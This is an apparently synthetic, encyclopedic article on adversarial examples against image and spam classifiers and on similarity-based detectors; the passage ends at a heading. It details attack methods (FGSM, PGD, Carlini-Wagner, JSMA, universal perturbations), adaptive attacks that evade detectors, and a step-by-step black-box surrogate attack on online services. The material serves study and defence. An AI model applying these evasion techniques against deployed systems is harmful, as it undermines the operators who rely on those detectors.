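# Adversarial examples and the defences that compare inputs with normal data

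## What an adversarial example is and what a defender can compare it with

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or chosen so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known kind is a photograph overlaid with noise so faint that people still see the same picture, but the model labels it as something else, for example an ostrich. Spam padded with harmless words is also an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, includes among the well-known cases a stop sign that a vision system mistakes for a speed limit sign.

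Many defences rest on the intuition that a tampered input should look out of place next to normal data. A similarity defence applies this intuition by comparing an input with normal data, a cleaned copy of the input or earlier queries, then accepting, rejecting or altering the input.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of k labels. For an image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses, 784 of them for a 28×28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit. The output of f also depends on its parameters, a long list of internal numbers. A neural network typically computes a score for each label, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the label with the highest probability.

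The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label y. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss over many labelled examples. This requires the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

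An attacker can apply the same calculation to the input, holding the parameters fixed and computing how the loss would change if each pixel got slightly brighter. The attacker then brightens some pixels and darkens others to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

### The definition

Take an input x with correct label y. The attacker looks for an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

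The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, every pixel of x′ must also stay within the valid range of brightness.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call such changes small but "intentionally worst-case", and choosing them deliberately accounts for most of their effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changes computed for one small network, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

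The definition above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and needs f(x′) = t, which is at least as hard to achieve. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, calls these attacks *error-generic* and *error-specific*, respectively. With only two labels, such as spam and not spam, they are the same.

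Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest change that produced a chosen label, without fixing a budget. Both approaches are common. A fixed budget gives a success rate at a given ε, while searching for the smallest change gives an average size of change.

An adversarial example is an evasion attack because it targets a finished model through its inputs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, so training produces a damaged model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input. *When Not to Classify* (2017) also lists reverse engineering, in which the attacker sends many queries to learn the model's decision rule. Poisoning is a problem for similarity defences because it can corrupt the data they compare inputs with. The defences below assume that the training data is clean.

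### Measuring the size of a change

Most work on images uses one of three norms to measure change. L0 counts how many pixels changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. Even for a nine-pixel image, the three norms can give very different values.

| Change to a 3×3 image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
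|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel brighter by 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All nine pixels brighter by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These changes are the same size under L2. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the uniform brightening, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the single bright dot. Interpreting ε therefore requires knowing both the norm and the brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in some papers and from 0 to 255 in others.

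None of these norms measures whether two pictures look the same. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition closer to the real idea, in which the model changes its answer, a human annotator does not, and the distance between the two images is small in the human's own feature space. Nobody can compute that distance, so researchers compute one on pixels. The pixel distance can be large even when two images look the same. For example, sliding a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every pixel value, but a viewer wouldn't notice. The distance can also be small when the correct answer has changed. A few dark pixels can close the top of a handwritten 4 and make it a 9, and the model is then right to change its answer.

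The change may not need to be small. Serban and colleagues point out that older work on spam let the attacker rewrite a message completely, and that a machine cannot distinguish inputs with small changes from inputs with large ones. The size of the change matters if a person will inspect the input, or if the attacker has to preserve something, like a sales pitch or working malicious code. Otherwise, the limit on size is mostly a convention that makes experiments comparable.

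### From spam filters to neural networks

The research began with email, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and payoffs. The filter was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in a test set. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, it missed all 481. They then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy, which missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. However, the simulated spammer still assumed that the ordinary filter was in place.

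That spammer also knew every weight in the ordinary filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered unrealistic. Their attacker sees only whether a test message gets through. The attacker starts from an honest message that passes and edits it towards the spam, a few words at a time, keeping an edit only if the filter still lets the message pass. Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could use, the median disguise cost between 10 and 34 changed words, and the median number of queries ran from about 9,000 to 261,000. (These figures leave out the runs, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other, in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered.)

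Researchers then used gradients to extend the attack to non-linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes attacks on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the budget was the number added. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The paper also argues that an attacker should use the whole budget to make the detector wrong with high confidence, because a defender can catch an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

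Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks had the same problem and named it "adversarial examples". For every network and every sample they tested, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Many of these images also fooled other networks, a property now called transfer.

### What the attacker knows

How an attacker works depends on what the target reveals.

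- With the parameters, the attacker can compute gradients directly. This is a white-box attack.
- With scores, meaning the model's probability for each label, the attacker can see whether a small edit helped even when the label stayed the same.
- With labels only, the attacker is in the position of Lowd and Meek's spammer and learns something only when the answer flips.
- With no access at all, the attacker can build a surrogate model, attack that, and count on transfer.

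An attack made without the model's parameters is a black-box attack, though Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. The two can have similar success rates. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogate PDF detectors on only 100 files, labelled by the target detector, and used them to evade the target almost as often as they did with full knowledge of it.

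Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A detector here is a test that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. An attacker with partial knowledge knows what kind of detector is in place and how it was trained, but not its parameters. An attacker with full knowledge also knows the parameters, and can search for an input that fools the classifier and detector together. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner treat the unaware attacker as the easiest test, which any detector should pass. A detector that fails it will also fail the harder ones. Passing it is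 weak evidence because, as in Dalvi's experiment, the attacker was not trying to beat the defence.

### Three things to compare with

The defender receives only x′ and cannot tell from it whether it was made by altering an original x. If the defender had x, subtracting it from x′ would reveal any change. Each similarity defence therefore compares x′ with a substitute for x.

One option is to check whether the input lies near the training data, either pixel by pixel or in an embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents an input at one of its layers. One reason to expect this to help is that, as Biggio and colleagues point out, a classifier's output doesn't indicate how common an input is, so the output can be confident in regions where there were no training examples.

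A defender can also make a cleaned copy of the input, for instance by blurring it or by rebuilding it with a model trained on normal data. If the classifier's answers on the input and the copy differ a lot, its answer on the input depended on details that the cleaning changed. In purification, the defender skips this comparison and classifies only the copy.

The defender can also keep a record of past queries and look for near-repeats. This is query comparison, which papers call stateful detection. An attacker like Lowd and Meek's sends thousands of messages that differ from one another by a few words, which honest users very rarely do.

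All of these methods are described as measuring "similarity", but they test for it in opposite directions, so an adversarial example may pass one kind of test and fail the other. Comparison with training data or with a cleaned copy raises an alarm when the input is too far from what is normal, while query comparison raises one when the input is too close to an earlier input.

Each comparison raises different false alarms. A test of distance from the training data flags honest but unusual inputs, and a cleaning test flags images with fine detail that the cleaning destroys. Query comparison flags honest users who send near-duplicates. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports a test of this with sequences of 50 queries. Some sequences were harmless, such as one image sent repeatedly with different random noise each time. Blacklight, an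 existing query-comparison system that relies on image similarity, flagged every sequence of highly similar queries, harmless or not. Tuning it to raise fewer false alarms also made it miss more attacks.

Attackers can also use similarity. Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that pulls the altered file towards regions dense with legitimate files. With this term, the attack needed more changes to evade the linear detector. But the term was what made the attack work against neural networks, because the gradient alone was close to zero for most malicious files and gave the search no direction to follow. To counter the attack, they suggested drawing the boundary more tightly around the legitimate class, which they expected to cause more false alarms.

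### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, such as the distance to the nearest training examples, and the defender sets a threshold. At a given threshold the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. They only make sense as a pair. When Carlini and Wagner tried two detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a detection rate of 70% came with a false-positive rate of 40%. (The detectors' inventors had not claimed that they worked on such pictures.)

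The tolerable number of false positives depends on the use, but it is usually very small. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking an honest email as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting one spam message through. Biggio and colleagues held the false-positive rate at 0.5% throughout. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. For example, if a service receives a million honest images and 100 adversarial ones a day, a detector that catches every attack but has a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 100 are real.

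AUC, the area under the curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for ranking detectors but is a poor guide to deployment, because much of the area comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept.

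The bypass rate is the share of all attempted adversarial examples that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, 900 fool the classifier, and the detector accepts 60 of those 900, the bypass rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. This is more useful to a defender than the detection rate, because flagging an input that the classifier would have got right anyway prevents no error. The bypass rate should be reported with the false-positive rate, the attacker's budget, and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

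## Attacks that use the model's own gradients

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model to explain why this makes an attack so much stronger than random noise, and their argument led them to the simplest gradient attack.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Take a classifier that computes a single score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and picks its label by whether the score is above or below zero. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest rise by moving each input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

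η = ε · sign(w).

Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32×32 pixels in three colours, so it has 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. One input can shift the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them together can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, which is about 0.96.

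If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random plus and minus ones is typically about √n in size, so random noise with the same budget typically shifts the score by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The chosen perturbation shifts it √3,072, or about 55, times as far. It would flip an image with a score of 0.5, while random noise would need to shift the score by 29 times its typical amount to do the same.

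The ratio grows with the number of inputs. For a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels it is about 388, although no single pixel changes by more than before. (These ratios assume weights of equal size. With unequal weights they are somewhat smaller.)

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on adversarial digits with ε = 0.25. They also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits, and one trained on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%.

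### From linear models to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because designers build them from almost linear parts, which are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that split the input space into many regions and are exactly linear within each one. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more region boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

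It does rule out the strict version, in which the network is one linear function around each image. But the attack only requires the slope at the original image to stay roughly accurate over a distance of ε, which is possible even across many regions if their slopes are similar.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. The sign of the network's output determines which of two labels it assigns. They prove that a single gradient step of bounded length changes the label with probability at least 0.95. Their proof sketch, for a slightly simpler version that follows the gradient continuously, has three parts.

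1. The output at the original image is probably no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient there probably has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3.

The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more along the whole path. Following the path for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

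The length of the path does not depend on the size of the image, but the norm of an image with n inputs grows roughly as √n. The change, as a fraction of the image's norm, is therefore about 1/√n times a constant that the theorem does not specify. For 3,072 inputs, 1/√n is 1.8%. This is essentially as small as possible, because fooling even a random linear classifier takes a change of that order.

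The result assumes an untrained network whose weights come from a standard random starting distribution. The network has a fixed number of layers, and no layer may be much wider than the one before. The activation function, the non-linear step after each layer, must be smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but allows smooth versions of it. The image must also be large enough. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) had covered ReLU networks without the limit on width, but its proof shows only that a nearby adversarial example exists, not how to find one.

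Both results concern untrained networks, which cannot yet perform a task accurately, so neither proves that a trained network is fragile. Training could in principle remove the weakness. But the proofs suggest that a function of thousands of inputs is normally vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations before training, and that this vulnerability is not a sign that a training run went wrong.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

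For a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes it once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

∇ₓL(x, y) is the list of slopes of the loss for the correct label y, one slope for each input value. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the desired label t and subtracts the step, which makes t more likely.

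The fast gradient sign method takes very little compute and often works against undefended networks. With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network to about 87%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

But a single step in a straight line is a crude way to increase the model's loss, because the loss surface is curved. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a simple trade-off, in which a larger ε makes an error more likely and the change easier to see. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found a less regular pattern when they attacked the Inception v3 network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the smallest values of ε they tried, starting at 2, already halved its accuracy. Accuracy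 then stayed about the same until ε reached 32, and fell to almost zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

FGSM leaves a conspicuous trace because it moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, including pixels in clear sky or on the blank background of a digit. For an image with n pixel values, the L2 size of the change is about ε√n, the maximum that the L∞ budget allows. For a CIFAR-10 picture and ε = 8/255, that is about 1.74. The attacker can't control where the step ends, so the result may lie far beyond the decision boundary or fall short of it.

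### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious improvement is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at brightness 100 and ε is 8, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step takes it from 107 to 109, clipping sets it to 108. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8.

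They also made a targeted version that pushes each image towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. ImageNet has many near-identical labels, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version could change it from a dog to an aeroplane, and it made the network misclassify most images even when the changes to each image were fairly small.

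In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the same procedure from a random point within the budget. They call it projected gradient descent (PGD) because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative, and "projection" means bringing a point back into the allowed set, which for an L∞ budget is done by clipping.

PGD might have been unreliable, because a network's loss has many separate peaks and an attack that climbs the nearest one could miss a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, without extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, and so describe PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. Their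 experiments don't rule out an isolated higher peak, but one would be hard to find by following gradients.

Taking several small steps can work far better than taking one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a standard network, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. A single FGSM step succeeded on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps succeeded on 99.6%. (Variants that carry momentum over from earlier steps are useful mainly for fooling other models.) The gap between one step and several is narrower on networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

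FGSM can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes in its review of gradient attacks. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can get 70% of those right, so FGSM had failed to find the errors.

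PGD has the same cap per pixel as FGSM, but its changes are less uniform. A pixel's change ends at the cap if its gradient keeps the same sign, and below it if the sign keeps changing. PGD also continues to raise the loss after the label has changed, which for most classifiers drives the probability of the correct label towards zero. A test that flags low-confidence predictions is therefore unlikely to flag a PGD example.

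The finer pattern can be more fragile, though. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the prints. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that images made with FGSM survived this best and those made with the least-likely-label method survived it worst. This result is encouraging for defences that compare an input with a cleaned copy, since printing and photographing an image removes fine detail much as cleaning does.

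### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

PGD searches for the worst input within a fixed perturbation budget. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) sets no budget and searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label.

For a linear classifier with two labels, f(x) = w·x + b, there is an exact answer. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to it runs along w:

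r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

In the worked example above, the weights have an L2 length of about 0.55. An image with a score of 0.5 is therefore 0.90 away from the boundary, and reaching it takes a change of about four brightness levels per input. FGSM with ε = 8/255 would have changed each input by eight levels and gone well past the boundary.

For a network, DeepFool treats f as linear around the current point, moves to where that linear version reaches zero, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. With more than two labels, it first estimates the distance to each competitor k:

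|f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖.

Here f_k is the score for label k, and y is the label that the classifier gave to the original image. DeepFool then moves towards the competing label with the smallest estimate, so the attacker cannot choose the final label. Because the procedure can end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that would alter the label.

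On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. This comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM, which was designed for a different norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also set its ε just high enough to fool the network on 90% of the data, so many images were changed more than necessary. The older method of Szegedy and colleagues did almost as well as DeepFool on CIFAR-10, at 2.4%, but took over 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one.

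The 1/√n in the proofs is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and about 0.26% for a 224×224 photograph, and DeepFool's figures for trained networks are surprisingly close to both. The match may be partly luck, since the theorem doesn't specify its constant. It is poor for handwritten digits, where 1/√n is 3.6% and DeepFool's figure was 11% or 20%, depending on the network.

A DeepFool example is hard to recognise by the size of its change, but it sits just past the decision boundary, so the classifier's two highest scores are almost tied. A defender can flag near-ties, though this also flags unaltered images that are ambiguous. A slight blur may be enough to restore the correct label.

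### Choosing the confidence: the Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also look for a small change, but let the attacker choose both the final label and how far past the boundary to go. Their attack works on the logits, the raw scores Z that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. For a target label t, its L2 version searches for the x′ that minimises

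‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 9, ℓ is 5, and the attack can reduce it by raising the target's logit or lowering the other. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling as soon as the two logits are level, so the example ends barely past the boundary. With κ = 20, ℓ continues to fall until the target's logit leads by 20, when the network assigns the target a probability e²⁰, or about 500 million, times that of the next most likely label.

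The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely changes the image and the label stays the same, while if it is too large, the size of the change has almost no effect on the search. The attack therefore repeats the search with different values of c, narrowing down to the smallest one that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, it writes each as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searches over v, which can be any number. For untargeted attacks, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used toolkit, gives a version of ℓ that reaches its minimum once any wrong label leads the original one by κ.

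In their later study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner explain why using logits was important. Probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c gives a good balance. Logits usually vary over only one order of magnitude.

The first notable defence the attack broke was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened output probabilities of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner's attacks found an adversarial example for every image on both kinds of network. In an extreme case on ImageNet, they changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

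On one CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 change in their later study was 0.169, about a tenth of the 1.74 that FGSM uses with ε = 8/255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 input values, a change of 0.169 would alter each by less than one brightness level. The attack can also change some values more than others, because it makes the changes that reduce the loss most for their size.

The model's confidence is no longer a reliable clue, because the attacker sets it through κ. A low κ produces near-ties between the top two classes, as DeepFool does. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes detecting the opposite extreme, "over-optimized" examples, with a threshold on their logits. An attacker who knows that a defence checks for near-ties or for extreme logits can presumably pick a κ between the two.

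### Changing only a few pixels: the saliency-map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Carlini and Wagner credit to Papernot and colleagues, keeps the L0 size of the change small. It uses gradients to rank pixels. For a target label t, let aᵢ be the slope of t's score with respect to pixel i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the slopes of all the other labels' scores. If aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, brightening the pixel helps the target and hurts its competitors. The saliency of the pixel is then

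Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ|,

and it is zero in all other cases. For example, a pixel with slopes of 0.5 and −0.4 has a saliency of 0.2, while a pixel with slopes of 0.9 and +0.1 has none, because brightening it would help the competitors too. The attack changes the highest-ranked pixels by a large amount, recomputes the ranking, and continues until the label changes or it has used up its allowance of pixels. The usual version chooses pixels in pairs, since few single pixels meet both conditions.

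Unlike FGSM, this attack leaves most of the image untouched and makes a few pixels differ sharply from their neighbours. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings removes many of these outliers, so comparing the image with a filtered copy works well against this attack. A defence that measures average change over the whole image may barely detect it.

### One perturbation for many images

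The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images. The linear argument helps explain why this can work, since in a linear model ε · sign(w) depends on the model, not on the image, and raises every input's score by the same amount.

For networks, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) defines the goal as finding the one ξ within the budget that maximises the expected loss over the data. In practice the attacker maximises an average over m images:

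(1/m) · Σᵢ L(xᵢ + ξ, yᵢ).

PGD can do this with little modification. At each step, it computes the average gradient over a fresh random batch of images, uses it to update ξ, and clips the result. The original method builds on DeepFool and goes through a set of images one by one. When the current pattern fails on an image, the method adds the smallest change that would make it work there, then brings the result back within the budget.

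*Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (2021) reports in its review of attacks that a small sample of images is enough to make an adversarial pattern that also works on other images and on networks with other architectures. The attacker can then apply the pattern to each image with a single addition.

Adding the same pattern to every image also makes the attack vulnerable. A single altered image may look no stranger than a PGD example, but if a defender averages many of them, the pictures blur together and the pattern remains. A defence that examines each input separately can't exploit this.

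### AutoAttack, the standard battery

With so many attacks, each with its own settings, a researcher could easily test a new defence with a badly tuned attack and report a flattering result. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, was meant to remove this freedom. It combines four attacks that need no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss;
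- a targeted version of the same attack, with a loss based on differences between logits;
- an attack that, like DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary;
- a random search that changes square patches and uses only the model's scores.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that one attack fools the model on 50 images out of 100 and another on 48, with 45 images in common. Together they fool it on 53, so the accuracy under attack is 47%, lower than either attack alone would indicate. The random search is partly a check on the other attacks. If it succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, the defence has probably hidden its gradients rather than removed its errors.

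AutoAttack became the usual way to compare classifiers under a fixed perturbation budget, but it is less informative about similarity defences. It targets the classifier and is not designed to evade a separate detector, so catching its output shows only that a detector works against an attacker who is unaware of it. Its PGD components are also designed to produce a high loss, so they test the low-confidence region near the decision boundary less thoroughly.

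### Why simple attacks flattered the detectors

Several early detectors worked very well against FGSM and JSMA. When Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors with their own L2 attack, six were much less effective than believed, even though the attack did not take the detectors into account.

One of these detectors is a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version obtained in training caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Another detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags inputs on which the answers disagree. On handwritten digits it caught 96% of the simple examples with a false-positive rate below 1%, but only 75% of the Carlini-Wagner ones.

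The detectors had most likely learned to recognise FGSM itself. It changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, which is easy to detect, and a detector that relies on this pattern may miss other adversarial examples. FGSM's changes are also larger than necessary, which makes them easier to detect with any test based on distance. Handwritten digits make detection easier still, because their border pixels are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner found that one statistical detector worked on digits because the adversarial examples had slightly brighter borders. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the same test could not distinguish adversarial images from normal ones.

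The detection rate can also include failed attacks. FGSM failed on about half of the images in the ResNet-50 test by Wang and colleagues. Flagging those images still counts as a successful detection unless the researcher excludes them or reports the bypass rate.

A stronger attack doesn't defeat every detector, however. The detector based on random switching caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, a higher share than on handwritten digits. Two detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner examples of digits caught about 98% of new ones, but both did badly on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker didn't know about them. To beat these two on digits, and the random-switching detector on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner had to design the attack to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

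## Why an attack on one model fools another

Gradient attacks can also work against a target whose parameters are secret, if adversarial examples made for another model reliably transfer to it. The attacker downloads or trains a surrogate model, runs a gradient attack on it, and submits the resulting examples to the target.

According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples made for one model also fool another, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

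### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by altering handwritten digits just enough for one model to get all of them wrong, then giving the altered digits to other models. Two of their networks made no errors on the unaltered digits, so all the errors in this table come from the alterations.

| Source of the change | Typical change per pixel | Errors of the smaller network | Errors of the larger network |
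|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the smaller network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% |
| Attack on the larger network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Attack on a linear classifier with very small weights | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |

Digits altered to fool the larger network caused four times as many errors in the smaller one as random noise did, even though the noise was more than four times as large. Attacks transferred much less well from the smaller network to the larger one.

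Szegedy and colleagues also split the training data into two separate halves of 30,000 digits and trained networks on each. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for networks trained on one half still fooled networks trained on the other, so the weaknesses can't come only from the particular examples in a network's training data.

A transfer rate can be misleading if it includes ordinary errors. The linear classifier with very small weights got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong, so its 22.7% error rate on digits altered to fool the other linear classifier shows little transfer.

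### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker who has no large labelled dataset can train a surrogate using labels from the target. The paper's attacker sees only the label that the target gives to each image.

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
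2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a surrogate F on the labelled images.
4. From each image x with label y, make a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the surrogate's output for label y and λ is the size of the step.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Step 4 moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output, so the target's label for the new image helps show where the target's decision boundary is. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing the queries with random noise, but the surrogates didn't learn. The surrogate's architecture had relatively little effect on the attack's success.

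The researchers tested the method on models that three online services had trained for them without revealing the parameters. They had set up the models through their own accounts, so the tests didn't attack anyone's live product. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. For Amazon and Google, the surrogate was a simple logistic regression. The method also got past some earlier defences that made adversarial examples harder to compute on the target, because the attacker computes them on a surrogate without those defences.

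*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends this approach to other kinds of model. Both neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every kind of model it studied except decision trees.

### More steps can mean less transfer

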